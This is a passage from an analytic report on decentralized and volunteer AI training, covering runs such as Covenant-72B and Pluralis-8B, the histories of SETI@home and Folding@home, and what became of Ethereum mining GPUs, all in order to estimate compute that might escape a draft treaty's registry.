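| Consilience | Internet | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
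| K2 | One cluster | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B on two of these tests with little more than half the compute. However, researchers have learned to choose better training text since Llama 2 came out in 2023, and that improvement can easily hide any efficiency lost by training over the internet. K2 is a fairer comparison because it used a similar amount of compute, but it also differs from Covenant-72B in its data and settings. Epoch AI's rule from the Google experiments predicts that training with 17 copies of a model needs about 1.7 times the compute of training with one. These scores are not enough to confirm or rule out a penalty of that size.

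### Pluralis-8B and its contributors

Pluralis Research designed its run around smaller cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes the run and the software of the same name. From May 14 to June 23, 2026, the run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Outsiders could join with consumer cards, workstation cards or one data-center card, the L40S. Agora could have used faster chips, but Pluralis excluded them to test the system under the hardest conditions.

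Agora splits the model into seven pipeline stages. Nodes compress results a hundredfold before passing them between stages, and copies of the same stage average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own cloud machines. Outside contributors could join only the five middle stages, each holding four of the model's 32 layers. A typical middle stage had 16 copies, four belonging to Pluralis and about twelve to contributors.

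Of the 330 contributor nodes, 55% used an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, NVIDIA's most powerful gaming cards, 22% used an L40S, and 23% used an RTX 6000 Ada or RTX PRO 6000, which NVIDIA sells for professional workstations. Each node counts equally in these figures, whether it stayed for an hour or a month. Among the cards online at a given moment, the share of 4090s fell from about 32% in late May to 9% in late June, while that of 5090s rose from 17% to 31%. By then the L40S was the most common card, at 35%, and gaming cards were a minority.

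Few of the machines that held these cards resembled a home PC. Agora keeps part of the data it stores for each parameter during training in the computer's main memory to free space on the card, so contributors needed at least 80 gigabytes of main memory. A gaming PC usually has 16 to 64. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes, which suggests a server, and some had 2 terabytes. Contributors also needed a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, a download speed of 200 Mbps and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The median download speed was 703 Mbps. Many of the gaming cards were probably in rented servers or small server rooms, so the run is a good test of consumer chips but a weaker test of training on home computers.

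Pluralis admitted at most 60 contributors at once and reached that limit within two days. After that, newcomers replaced those who left. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures, including nodes that left and came back, which implies an average stay of about three days.

Staying that long mattered because a new node contributed nothing at first. By the time it had downloaded its part of the model, the other nodes had usually updated theirs, so it spent 400 steps only receiving updated parameters, then another 100 processing text that did not yet count toward the run. At about 50 seconds per step, this took about seven hours. A PC that is free only while its owner sleeps would have to leave at about the time it finished catching up. Google's simulation of part-time learners, in which extra machines shortened training considerably, therefore does not apply to a system like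 this one.

Pluralis received applications from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them at least once. The applicants' software resent requests automatically, so Pluralis recorded 3.3 million requests and refused 99.98% of them, mostly because the run was full. More hardware was evidently available than Pluralis used. But 612 applicants is a small number, and a pool of hundreds of thousands of cards would require far more public interest.

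### How much of the work contributors did

When 60 contributors were online, Pluralis ran 44 nodes of its own: 8 in the first stage, 20 in the middle and 16 in the last. The first 5,000 of the run's 60,000 steps used no outside nodes. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

Counting nodes understates Pluralis's share of the computing power, because its cards were faster. The cards had a combined theoretical speed of 39,749 trillion FLOP/s, equal to about 40 H100s. The first and last stages, which belonged entirely to Pluralis, accounted for 30% of that. Cards in those stages averaged 504 trillion FLOP/s, exactly the rating of an RTX PRO 6000. If Pluralis used the same card in the middle stages, its 44 nodes supplied about 56% of the total speed and the 60 contributors about 44%. That leaves roughly 290 trillion FLOP/s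 per contributor, which is consistent with the mix of cards they brought.

Gaming cards supplied an even smaller share. NVIDIA rates the 4090 and 5090 at about 165 and 210 trillion FLOP/s, well below the L40S's 362 trillion. Given the mix of cards in late May, gaming cards would have provided about 30% of the contributors' speed, or an eighth of the whole pool's. By late June, their share of the pool would have been closer to a tenth.

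Contributors' cards also used a smaller share of their available speed. Utilization was 39% in the first stage and 36% in the last, but 19% to 22% in the middle stages. The difference is partly because Pluralis put more cards in the middle stages than it needed, so that departures would not slow the run. Network delay explains some of the rest. In the middle stages, cards typically waited 139 milliseconds for each piece of work and then took 276 milliseconds to process it. At 20% utilization, the 60 contributors' cards did about as much arithmetic as nine H100s at 40%.

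Connections faster than the required 200 Mbps did not increase the amount of work a contributor did. Distance seemed to matter more. Nodes with the longest network delays completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, but they also tended to have slower cards, so delay was not the only cause. The L40S completed more batches than the nominally faster RTX PRO 6000, so theoretical speed does not reliably predict how much a card contributes to a pooled run.

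### Efficiency and quality

Agora processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its cards could theoretically do. That rate is 63% of what an H100 cluster achieved when training the similar Llama 3.1 8B, so cards with the nominal speed of 40 H100s processed text about as fast as 25 H100s in a data center. This is a strong result for a system in which many nodes were strangers' machines that could leave at any moment.

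Processing tokens quickly doesn't guarantee that the model learns as much from each one. Avraham and colleagues trained a similar model on a dedicated cluster for the first 27,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's. They used the same compression and occasional averaging for both models to isolate the effect of unreliable machines, so the comparison leaves out any quality lost by using those methods instead of ordinary training. If Epoch AI's rule applied here, training with 16 copies would take about 1.7 times as much compute for the same result, and the pool's effective capacity would fall from 25 H100s to around 15. This is only a rough guess, because Google fitted that rule to a different method.

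Pluralis also stopped training after 60,000 steps, although it had set the learning rate to decline over 154,900, enough for 1.3 trillion tokens. Models usually improve noticeably as the learning rate falls toward zero, so the same hardware could probably have achieved a final loss lower than 2.41 with a shorter schedule.

Around step 40,000 a large group of contributors left the run simultaneously, and the loss recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. In a separate test on a model with about a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues deliberately made nodes fail during averaging. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed each round, and it picked up again after the faulty nodes had gone. Agora therefore makes any node quit if it fails two out of three consecutive rounds. This keeps training on course but excludes unreliable hardware,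 which includes much of the world's idle hardware.

It is unclear how much larger such a run could become. The last stage was the bottleneck in Pluralis-8B. Pluralis could have added cards to it but chose not to, because more copies would have drifted further apart and slowed learning enough to outweigh the gain in speed. A much bigger pool would therefore need a bigger model with more stages, and each extra stage adds a trip across the internet for every batch. Pluralis expects delays to be easier to hide in larger models, since each stage has more arithmetic to do in the meantime, but Pluralis-8B could not test that.

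### The two largest tests side by side

By the 6 × N × D rule, Pluralis-8B took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighteenth of the 4.8 × 10^23 for Covenant-72B. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10^22, presumably because they counted operations that the rule leaves out. Spread over 40 days, the measured figure comes to

3.08 × 10^22 ÷ 3.46 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s

or about 23 H100s at 40% utilization.

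| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside participants at once | 16.9 on average | up to about 60 |
| Minimum hardware per participant | 8 B200s | one 24-gigabyte card |
| Speed of that hardware, in H100s | 18 | about 0.2 |
| Average speed of the run, in H100s at 40% utilization | about 170 | about 23 |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at that speed | about 6 months | about 3.5 years |

A registry like the one in the draft treaty would have revealed the hardware behind Covenant-72B even if nobody knew about the run. The hardware behind Pluralis-8B would have been much harder to find, because even the fastest card was only half as fast as an H100, but it was also far less capable. INTELLECT-1 falls between the two, because a machine with eight H100s is at half the treaty's limit. Training each of the four models that started from scratch took between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a range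 in which the treaty would require approval but not impose a ban.

A larger open project, Marin, began training in August 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history. "Open" here means that the researchers publish their code, data and results during training. One foundation, run by NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori, donated the computing power. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, which keeps the training compute to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). This is almost six times the compute used for Covenant-72B. The run uses eleven NVIDIA systems with 72 chips each. An open project with a generous donor can therefore use more compute than any of the pooled runs described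 here with only eleven systems of new chips, although a registry would easily find them.

CrowdGPT is at the other extreme, with a model small enough for home computers to train without splitting it up. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* model card describes a network with about 658 million parameters that volunteers are meant to download and train together. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it requires about 10.5 gigabytes of memory, which a mid-range gaming card can provide. CrowdGPT released the model in 2026 with random parameters, so it cannot produce coherent text until volunteers have trained it. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take around 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% utilization could do in a day and a half.

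## The record of volunteer computing

CrowdGPT depends on volunteers, and Pluralis received 612 applications. Older projects recruited far more people. Scientists have asked the public to run calculations on home computers since the late 1990s, and two projects, SETI@home and Folding@home, each grew to about a million participants or devices. Neither trained a large model, but they provide the best evidence of how many people will lend a computer and for how long.

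### SETI@home and BOINC

SETI@home searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in May 1999, and a year of worldwide media coverage brought in about a million active participants, according to *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025). *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a company that promotes decentralized training, puts the peak at over five million, which probably includes everyone who ever signed up. People left as the coverage faded, and the number of active computers fell from 350,000 in 2006 to 140,000 in 2020. Their combined speed still rose from 100 trillion to 600 trillion FLOP/s, because home computers got faster and many now had GPUs.

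The team cut the recordings into 107-second pieces, each covering a narrow band of frequencies. Neighboring pieces overlapped by about 20 seconds so that a cut would not split a signal in two. Each piece was about half a megabyte. A volunteer's NVIDIA card typically took nine minutes to analyze one, and an ordinary processor took more than two hours. The volunteer's computer contacted the server only to fetch work and return results.

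Some of those results were wrong, because overheated processors made errors and a few volunteers hacked the software to get credit for work they had not done. The server therefore sent each piece to two computers and accepted the result only if the two results matched, allowing for small rounding differences. If they didn't match, a third computer did the work again. This halved the project's capacity, but the team later cut the loss to a few percent by checking computers only at random once they had returned several correct results in a row.

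Korpela and colleagues put the project's total at about 6 × 10^23 operations. That may be too high, since the speeds they give for 2006 to 2020 imply only about 1.5 × 10^23. Even the higher figure is only 25% more than the compute used for Covenant-72B, which took about 17 participants at a time some 80 days to train.

In 2005 SETI@home moved to BOINC, a platform that a Berkeley team built so that any scientist could run a volunteer computing project. Volunteers install one program and choose which projects to support. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) reports about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices, which together averaged 93 quadrillion FLOP/s. A project could get a quadrillion FLOP/s for about $100,000 a year, with volunteers paying for the hardware and electricity. Anderson priced the same speed on Amazon's cloud at $42 million.

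Anderson also estimated what volunteer computing could become. There were about 2 billion home computers, and current models could each do 3 trillion FLOP/s. Studies suggested that 5% to 10% of people who hear about volunteer computing take part, and that their desktops are available about 60% of the time. Multiplying these gives 180 to 360 quintillion FLOP/s, or 2,000 to 4,000 times what BOINC's volunteers supplied. Most of the gap comes from low participation. The 700,000 devices were 0.035% of all home computers, because most people never hear of volunteer computing. Any estimate of leakage that starts from the number of home GPUs has to account for how few owners might take part.

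Intel, HTC and Samsung each later promoted their own version of the BOINC program, but none of these efforts produced a significant lasting increase in volunteers. By 2018 about 200,000 volunteers remained, and surveys found that most were middle-aged men who worked in information technology.

### Folding@home and the spring of 2020

Folding@home simulates how proteins move. A Stanford group launched it in October 2000. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports that more than 40,000 participants contributed 10,000 years of processor time in about the first twelve months.

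Each step in a protein's motion depends on the one before, so the researchers could not split one long simulation into pieces and run them all at once. Instead, they start many short simulations from different shapes of the protein and combine the results into a statistical map of how often each shape turns into another. A volunteer's computer takes between tens of minutes and a few days to finish its piece. If it misses the deadline, the server gives the piece to someone else. Unlike SETI@home, the project normally runs each piece only once unless an error occurs.

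In March 2020 Folding@home began simulating proteins of the new coronavirus. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months, which they attribute to people who otherwise felt helpless and wanted to do something. TechPowerUp reported that researchers were rushing to create enough simulations for the new machines.

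| Date | Native speed (quadrillion FLOP/s) | "x86" speed (quadrillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump, March 2020 | 47 | 99 |
| About March 20, 2020 | 474 | 958 |
| March 25, 2020 | 768 | 1,555 |
| April 12, 2020 | about 1,200 | 2,430 |
| October 31, 2025 | 12.9 | 24.8 |

The first two rows come from a volunteer's post in the forum thread *F@H OS Stats*, and the third comes from Shilov's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020). Folding@home announced the peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s as "~2.4 exaFLOPS", a figure quoted in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). The native value for the peak is an estimate based on the ratio in the earlier rows.

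The two columns differ because a GPU can calculate some functions, such as exponentials, in a single operation, while an ordinary x86 processor needs many. According to Folding@home's *FLOPS* page, the project counts an exponential as one operation in the native column and 20 in the x86 column. Additions and multiplications count as one in both. Training consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications, so the native column is the right comparison for AI hardware.

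Folding@home estimated these speeds by counting active devices and multiplying by an assumed speed for each. The count was generous, since Shilov notes that a device was "active" if it had returned any work in the previous 50 days. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part within a three-day window. They got a peak of about 280,000 GPUs and 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s in x86 terms, less than half the announced figure.

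The 50-day rule also makes it hard to tell how long the surge lasted, because people who quit stayed in the count for weeks. In the forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!*, which predates NVIDIA's release of its RTX 30 cards in September 2020, one volunteer saw a total of 2.11 × 10^18 while nearly all machine counts were falling. Another doubted a later reading of 2.6 × 10^18 because the volunteers were not completing more work. The peak therefore probably lasted weeks or a few months, but the evidence is weak. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a thread from March 2025, a longtime volunteer told someone looking for older figures that the project had kept none.

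The later decline is much clearer. By October 2025, Folding@home ran at about 1% of its peak speed and roughly a quarter of its speed just before the jump. Its 12.9 quadrillion FLOP/s is about what 32 H100s deliver in training at 40% utilization. Another participant in the 2025 thread cited a third-party count of 8,000 to 12,000 active users, which included anyone who completed at least one piece of work a week.

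### Why training is a harder job for volunteers

SETI@home and Folding@home could use almost any home computer because each task fit in the computer's memory and needed nothing from other volunteers while it ran. Slow connections hardly mattered because half a megabyte of radio data kept a graphics card busy for nine minutes, whereas nodes that train a large model exchange gigabytes. Anderson describes volunteer computing as a poor fit for jobs that need extreme amounts of memory or very heavy network traffic relative to the computing, and training a large model needs both.

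Late results are another difficulty for training. A SETI@home result was just as useful a week late, but nodes training a shared model keep changing it. An update based on week-old parameters may repeat a correction the model has already received, or undo a newer one.

Errors also spread further in training than they did in SETI@home, where a bad result affected the analysis of only one piece of sky. A bad update changes the shared model and so affects everything the nodes do next. Repeating the work on a second computer could catch errors, but tiny rounding differences can grow over many steps, so even correct results may not match. BOINC has the same problem with physical simulations and handles it by sending both copies of a job to machines of the same type. A training pool could do the same, but it would have to do some of its work twice.

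Volunteers have had more success with machine learning when the work splits into independent pieces. Gensyn cites Leela Zero, a program that learned the board game Go between 2017 and 2021 from more than ten million games against itself. Volunteers' computers played the games, and a central machine used them to train the network. INTELLECT-2 later divided reinforcement learning for a language model in much the same way.

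In 2020 Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev proposed Learning@home, an early attempt to have volunteers do the training itself. It used a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a few of many sub-networks ("experts") process each piece of text. As Epoch AI describes it, different nodes held different experts, so no volunteer needed room for the whole model. In 2021 Michael Diskin and colleagues studied open collaborations that used data parallelism. Each machine processed as much text as it could, and the group updated the model once its members had together completed a large batch. About 40 participants trained a small Bengali language model this way. These projects showed that volunteers could train a shared model, but their groups were thousands of times smaller than Folding@home's.

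### Could the Folding@home peak have trained a large model?

Epoch AI used Folding@home's record to estimate how large decentralized training might become:

2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 100 days ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is close to the compute used to train GPT-4 and about half of that used for Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI offered the figure as a rough guide to the scale a network could reach, and most of the assumptions behind it make it too high.

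The largest error comes from the speed itself, which is in x86 terms and relies on the 50-day count. Zimmerman and colleagues assumed a native speed of 1.67 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. At that speed, the 280,000 GPUs in their three-day count would reach 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of Epoch AI's figure. This estimate leaves out the CPUs, which added little speed and would be of little use for training.

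The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on utilization. Epoch AI assumes that the cards would train as fast as they simulated proteins. The contributors' cards in Pluralis-8B reached about 20% of their theoretical speed, and at that rate a card needs a theoretical speed of 8.4 trillion FLOP/s to deliver 1.67 trillion. NVIDIA's GTX 1080, a high-end gaming card from 2016, is about that fast. The assumption is about right if the average volunteer in 2020 had a similar card, and too optimistic if the average card was slower.

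Numerical precision makes the estimate too low for newer hardware. Protein simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers, while training can use 16-bit numbers, which an RTX 4090 processes about twice as fast. Most gaming cards in use in 2020 gained little or nothing from the switch. Newer cards are also much faster overall. If 280,000 people joined with 4090s at 20% utilization, they would supply 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly four times Epoch AI's figure. This is optimistic, since a 4090 is much faster than the card in a typical gaming PC.

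Memory is a more serious problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP implies a model with about 420 billion parameters, which takes up 6.7 terabytes during training. A GTX 1080 has 8 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model would need more than 800 cards passing results to one another over home connections. Pluralis-8B, by comparison, used seven stages. The 280,000 cards would hold about 330 copies. By Epoch AI's own rule for the extra compute that additional copies require, they would need about three times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Epoch AI mentions that penalty elsewhere but does not apply it here.

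Finally, the calculation assumes that the peak lasted 100 days, from mid-April to late July 2020. Forum posts suggest that people were already leaving by summer, so this assumption too is somewhat generous, and it would be far too generous for a run of a year or more. Nodes that come and go also disrupt a training run more than they disrupt Folding@home. New nodes joining Pluralis-8B, for example, spent hours catching up.

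Correcting for speed and extra copies reduces the effective capacity of the 2020 crowd to a little over 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, assuming somebody could have solved the memory problem. That would not have been enough to produce a GPT-4, but the crowd's raw arithmetic would still have been four times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A repeat of the largest volunteer effort on record, even with old cards, could therefore matter under the strictest rules.

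### What made people take part

Each of the two largest groups of volunteers formed around a public cause while it was in the news worldwide, and shrank once coverage faded. Electricity bills probably sped up the decline. The longtime volunteer in *Historical TFLOPS stats* recalled that enthusiasm for Folding@home lasted about a month, until "power bills started coming in". A graphics card that draws 300 watts day and night uses 216 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs nearly $40 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. A project that broke a pause would have trouble attracting that many volunteers, since the publicity that recruits a million people would also alert the authorities.

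Credits kept a smaller group going for years. SETI@home published rankings of the volunteers and teams that had done the most computing, and some people bought machines with several GPUs just to climb the rankings. Others recruited friends and family for their team. Early BOINC volunteers hesitated to join new projects because their credits would start again from zero, so the developers added up each person's credits across all projects. These hobbyists are valuable to a training run because they stay and tend to own good hardware, but there are few of them.

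Gensyn argues that volunteer projects stay small because contributors bear all the costs, and that paying them would remove this limit. Bitcoin supports the argument, since miners built the network's machines and sites to earn money, and Epoch AI values these at about $30 billion. But people who compute for profit choose the most efficient equipment they can get. Bitcoin mining moved from home computers to warehouses of ASICs, and Covenant-72B, which also paid its participants, ran on data-center chips. Payment can attract much more hardware than a good cause can, but much of it will be in places that a cluster registry would cover.

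## What happened to the GPUs that mined Ethereum

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, paid people to run graphics cards for seven years. Under its original system, proof of work, computers raced to guess a number that let them add the next batch of transactions and collect a reward. On September 15, 2022, in a change called the Merge, Ethereum switched to proof of stake. People now deposit coins for the right to confirm transactions, which takes hardly any computing power.

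The Merge works as a natural experiment on idle GPUs. It eliminated the main source of income from millions of cards in one day, and eleven weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which sharply increased demand for AI hardware. Owners therefore had a strong incentive to find out whether their cards were good for training.

### How many cards there were

Nobody counted the GPUs that mined Ethereum, but their number can be estimated from the hash rate, which is the number of guesses per second across the network. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) puts the hash rate at 874 trillion per second a week before the switch. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) uses thousands of miners' own measurements. The median card drew 109 watts, and typical hardware made 0.38 to 0.48 million guesses per second for each watt, so a typical card made about 41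 to 52 million guesses per second.

Some of the hash rate came from ASICs, which can't train AI models. Both studies describe them as a minor part of the network without giving a share, so the table includes estimates for 10% and 20%. Its last row uses the faster cards owned by the mining company Hive, which averaged about 74 million guesses per second each.

| Guesses per second per card | GPUs if ASICs did 10% of the work | GPUs if ASICs did 20% |
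|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 19 million | 17 million |
| 52 million | 15 million | 13 million |
| 74 million | 11 million | 9 million |

On the day of the switch, Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) guessed that the number of GPUs was closer to 20 million. Fifteen million seems a fair middle figure. Hashrate Index valued all the cards at $7.19 billion, or about $480 each if there were 15 million.

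Few of the GPUs that mined Ethereum were in gaming PCs, at least until miners began selling them. McDonald looked at about 70,000 machines in one mining pool and found that those with a single card supplied only 3% of the pool's hash rate, while those with around six or more supplied 74%. Miners call these larger machines rigs, and most are used only for mining.

### Where the cards went

Many miners first tried other coins. Kiffer and colleagues converted the hash rates of 20 smaller coins into Ethereum equivalents and found that, at the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's computing power had moved to them. The hash rate of the largest, Ethereum Classic, rose from 50 to 308 trillion guesses per second.

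But these coins pay out a roughly fixed amount, however many people mine them, so the newcomers left less for each miner. *An Event Study of the Ethereum Transition to Proof-of-Stake* (2022) cites falls of about 84% and 97% in the rewards for mining Ethereum Classic and Ravencoin within a day. Tom's Hardware found that an RTX 3090's earnings fell from about $2.80 a day before the Merge to $0.65 afterwards, less than the $0.80 it used in electricity. According to The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge*, Ethan Vera of the mining firm Luxor said that Ethereum Classic was no longer profitable even with electricity below 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that 20% to 30% of miners had shut down.

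About 23% of former Ethereum miners were still mining a month after the Merge, according to a tally quoted in *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022). By March 2023 the share was at least 12%, and mining paid about an eighth of what it had before. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts from people who kept mining because they expected prices to rise, believed in the coin, or wanted the heat.

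Even 12%, or roughly 100 trillion guesses per second, probably overstates how many GPUs were left, because the ASICs that mined Ethereum can also mine Ethereum Classic. Before the switch, The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge* reported that one company, BIT Mining, might move its machines there. If ASICs had done 10% of Ethereum's mining, they alone could account for most of that 12%.

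Other owners sold their cards. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reported that many cards had halved in price since January, partly because miners were selling theirs, and Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) recorded a similar fall in eBay prices. Cards that gamers bought became ordinary home GPUs, so any estimate that adds old mining cards to today's gaming cards counts them twice. NVIDIA's mining-only GPUs were harder to sell because they had no video outputs. McDonald estimates from their sales that they supplied 28 trillion guesses per second, about 3% of the network. These and an unknown number of other cards went into storage or to scrap.

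Some Ethereum mining sites switched to Bitcoin rather than keep their space and power for GPUs. Bitcoin's hash rate rose by about 20% soon after the Merge, and DSHR's Blog attributes this mainly to miners using the freed electricity and rack space for Bitcoin ASICs. Vera put the part that came from Ethereum sites at only about 4% of Bitcoin's computing power, and cooler weather also contributed to the rise. On either account, some of the GPUs lost the buildings and power supply that had let them operate as a fleet.

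### The miners that moved into AI

Hive had better hardware for the change than most miners. According to Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge*, its 38,000 NVIDIA cards included A4000s, A5000s, A6000s and A40s, which NVIDIA sells for workstations and data centers. In a 2023 company newsletter, *HIVE’s Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*, Sharp said that Hive was turning the whole fleet into a cloud service. Its chief executive hoped for $100 million a year in revenue, according to Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*. That works out to 30 cents per card per hour if every card is rented all the time.

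Researchers at Columbia University used Hive's A40s remotely for two months to train language models, according to Value the Markets' *HIVE's Innovation in AI Training Across Borders*. So former mining hardware can train models, at least when it is a 48-gigabyte data-center card. But Pandey (2024) reported in *From Bitcoin Mining to AI* that Hive bought 96 new H100s for its AI business in January 2024. Even if Hive's old cards were all as slow as the A4000, their combined theoretical speed was about 30 times that of the new H100s. A company with that much idle computing power would be unlikely to buy more unless customers wanted something else, such as memory and fast links.

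Hut 8, another large miner, had only 180 GPUs to convert. It had installed them a month before the Merge, intending to use them for AI and rendering. Both companies also expanded in Bitcoin, and both reported major losses in the period that Kiffer and colleagues studied.

CoreWeave is the best-known case. Its founders were three commodities traders who mined as a hobby (Fortune, 2024). They bought their first GPU in 2016 and ran it on a pool table in a Manhattan office, then filled a garage in New Jersey, according to Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*. One founder said they peaked at 50,000 consumer NVIDIA cards and were for a time the world's largest Ethereum miner, according to All Global News' *CoreWeave IPO*. By the end of 2024, the company ran more than 250,000 GPUs for customers such as Microsoft and Meta.

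The mining cards do not seem to have become an AI cloud, judging by the accounts in CoreWeave's *Prospectus* of March 2025. The company closed its mining business in September 2022. It spent $72 million on property and equipment that year, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $8.7 billion in 2024. At $480 each, 50,000 gaming cards would be worth $24 million, or 0.2% of that three-year spending. TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave's AI Pivot Paid Off* (2026) comes close to the opposite view when it describes surplus GPUs as the company's launchpad.

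Mining also covered CoreWeave's costs while it tried out new services, starting with 3D rendering in 2018–2019, according to TBPN Digest's *CoreWeave co-founder Brian Venturo on GPU cloud infrastructure* (2025). The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) puts mining income at $9.7 million in 2022, when the cloud business earned $15.8 million. The mining cards brought in an early AI customer, a text adventure game that needed somewhere to run its model. They also led to a partnership with NVIDIA, which gave CoreWeave access to new chips when these were scarce. Mining left CoreWeave, which now trains models on H100s, with experience but very little usable hardware.

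Hive, Hut 8 and CoreWeave together had about 88,000 cards, or 0.6% of a fleet of 15 million. Other owners offered theirs on rental marketplaces, so the total that did some AI work was larger, but nobody has reported a conversion on the scale of the fleet. This is good evidence that the AI industry did not want the cards, even though it badly wanted GPUs at the time. It is weaker evidence about how well the cards could train models if pooled over the internet, because the software for that barely existed in 2022.

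### What a mining rig could contribute to training

Mining needs little from a computer besides its graphics cards. Each card has to hold a few gigabytes of data and read them quickly, but it exchanges almost nothing with the rest of the machine. Miners therefore spent little on everything else. McDonald notes that the other parts of a purpose-built rig, including the processor, may use as little as 20 watts. Rigs often have 8 gigabytes of main memory, while Pluralis-8B required 80. Each card usually connects through one data lane instead of the sixteen in a gaming PC. That lane carries at most about 1 gigabyte per second, compared with up to 900 gigabytes per second between H100s in one server.

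Take a rig with six RTX 3070s, a popular mining card with 8 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA rates the card at about 41 trillion FLOP/s for training with 16-bit numbers, so the rig has a theoretical speed of 244 trillion, a quarter of an H100's. Suppose it reaches 20% utilization, like the contributors' cards in Pluralis-8B:

244 trillion × 0.20 ≈ 49 trillion FLOP/s

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed delivers 396 trillion operations per second, so one H100 matches about eight rigs, or 49 cards. Eight rigs use about 6 kilowatts while mining. CoreWeave had about 1.4 kilowatts of power per GPU in its data centers, so the rigs need roughly four times as much electricity for the same training.

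Many rigs were much worse. In figures McDonald took from the mining software HiveOS in November 2021, about 9% of all cards were RTX 3070s and 15% were AMD's RX 580, a 2017 card with no special circuits for AI arithmetic.

| | Six RTX 3070s | Six RX 580s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 48 GB | 48 GB |
| Theoretical speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 244 | 37 |
| Speed at 20% utilization | 49 | 7 |
| Rigs needed to match one H100 at 40% | 8 | 53 |

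Even 20% is generous. McDonald found that cards used about 74% of their rated power while mining, and miners often lowered the power further. Six RTX 3070s need over 1,300 watts at full power, but a typical rig drew about 750. To train AI on the rig, the owner would have to fit a larger power supply or run the cards more slowly. Mining at lower power put less strain on the chips, but the cards ran day and night for years, which wears out fans and memory cooling.

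Still, by the figures in the table, the whole 2022 fleet of 2.5 million rigs could have done the work of between 47,000 and 300,000 H100s, ignoring any efficiency lost by spreading a training run over so many machines. No AI company had anything like that much computing power in one place at the time.

This number is misleading because the rigs have little memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, 3 billion parameters would fill a rig's 48 gigabytes and leave no memory for the computation itself, so 2 billion is a realistic limit. Splitting a model of that size across the six cards is feasible even with their slow connections, since a pipeline would send only about 20 megabytes per second. If someone connected 10,000 of the better rigs, each with its own copy of the model, they would do as much arithmetic as 1,230 H100s. But by Epoch AI's rule, training with 10,000 copies takes six times as much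 compute as training with one, so the 60,000 cards would have the effective capacity of about 200 H100s.

Two hundred H100s would train a 2-billion-parameter model, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, in under two hours, so the pool has far more computing power than a model of that size can use. To train a larger model, the organizers would have to split each copy across rigs connected over the internet. A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would need at least 135 rigs per copy. That is nearly twenty times as many stages as Pluralis-8B had, and the rigs fall well short of Pluralis-8B's entry requirements.

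A group that kept its rigs in one building would have better links between them, but 27 of these rigs would exceed the draft treaty's memory limit.

### What is left in 2026

By December 2026, the RTX 3070 model is six years old and the RX 580 is nine. AMD has dropped the RX 580 from its main AI software. If a tenth of the cards broke or went to scrap each year, nearly 10 million of the original 15 million would still work, but that rate is a guess. The working cards are mostly in gaming PCs, cupboards and small mining operations, so the fleet has largely gone as a separate reserve of computing power. The share still in racks is probably well under the 12% that was still mining in March 2023.

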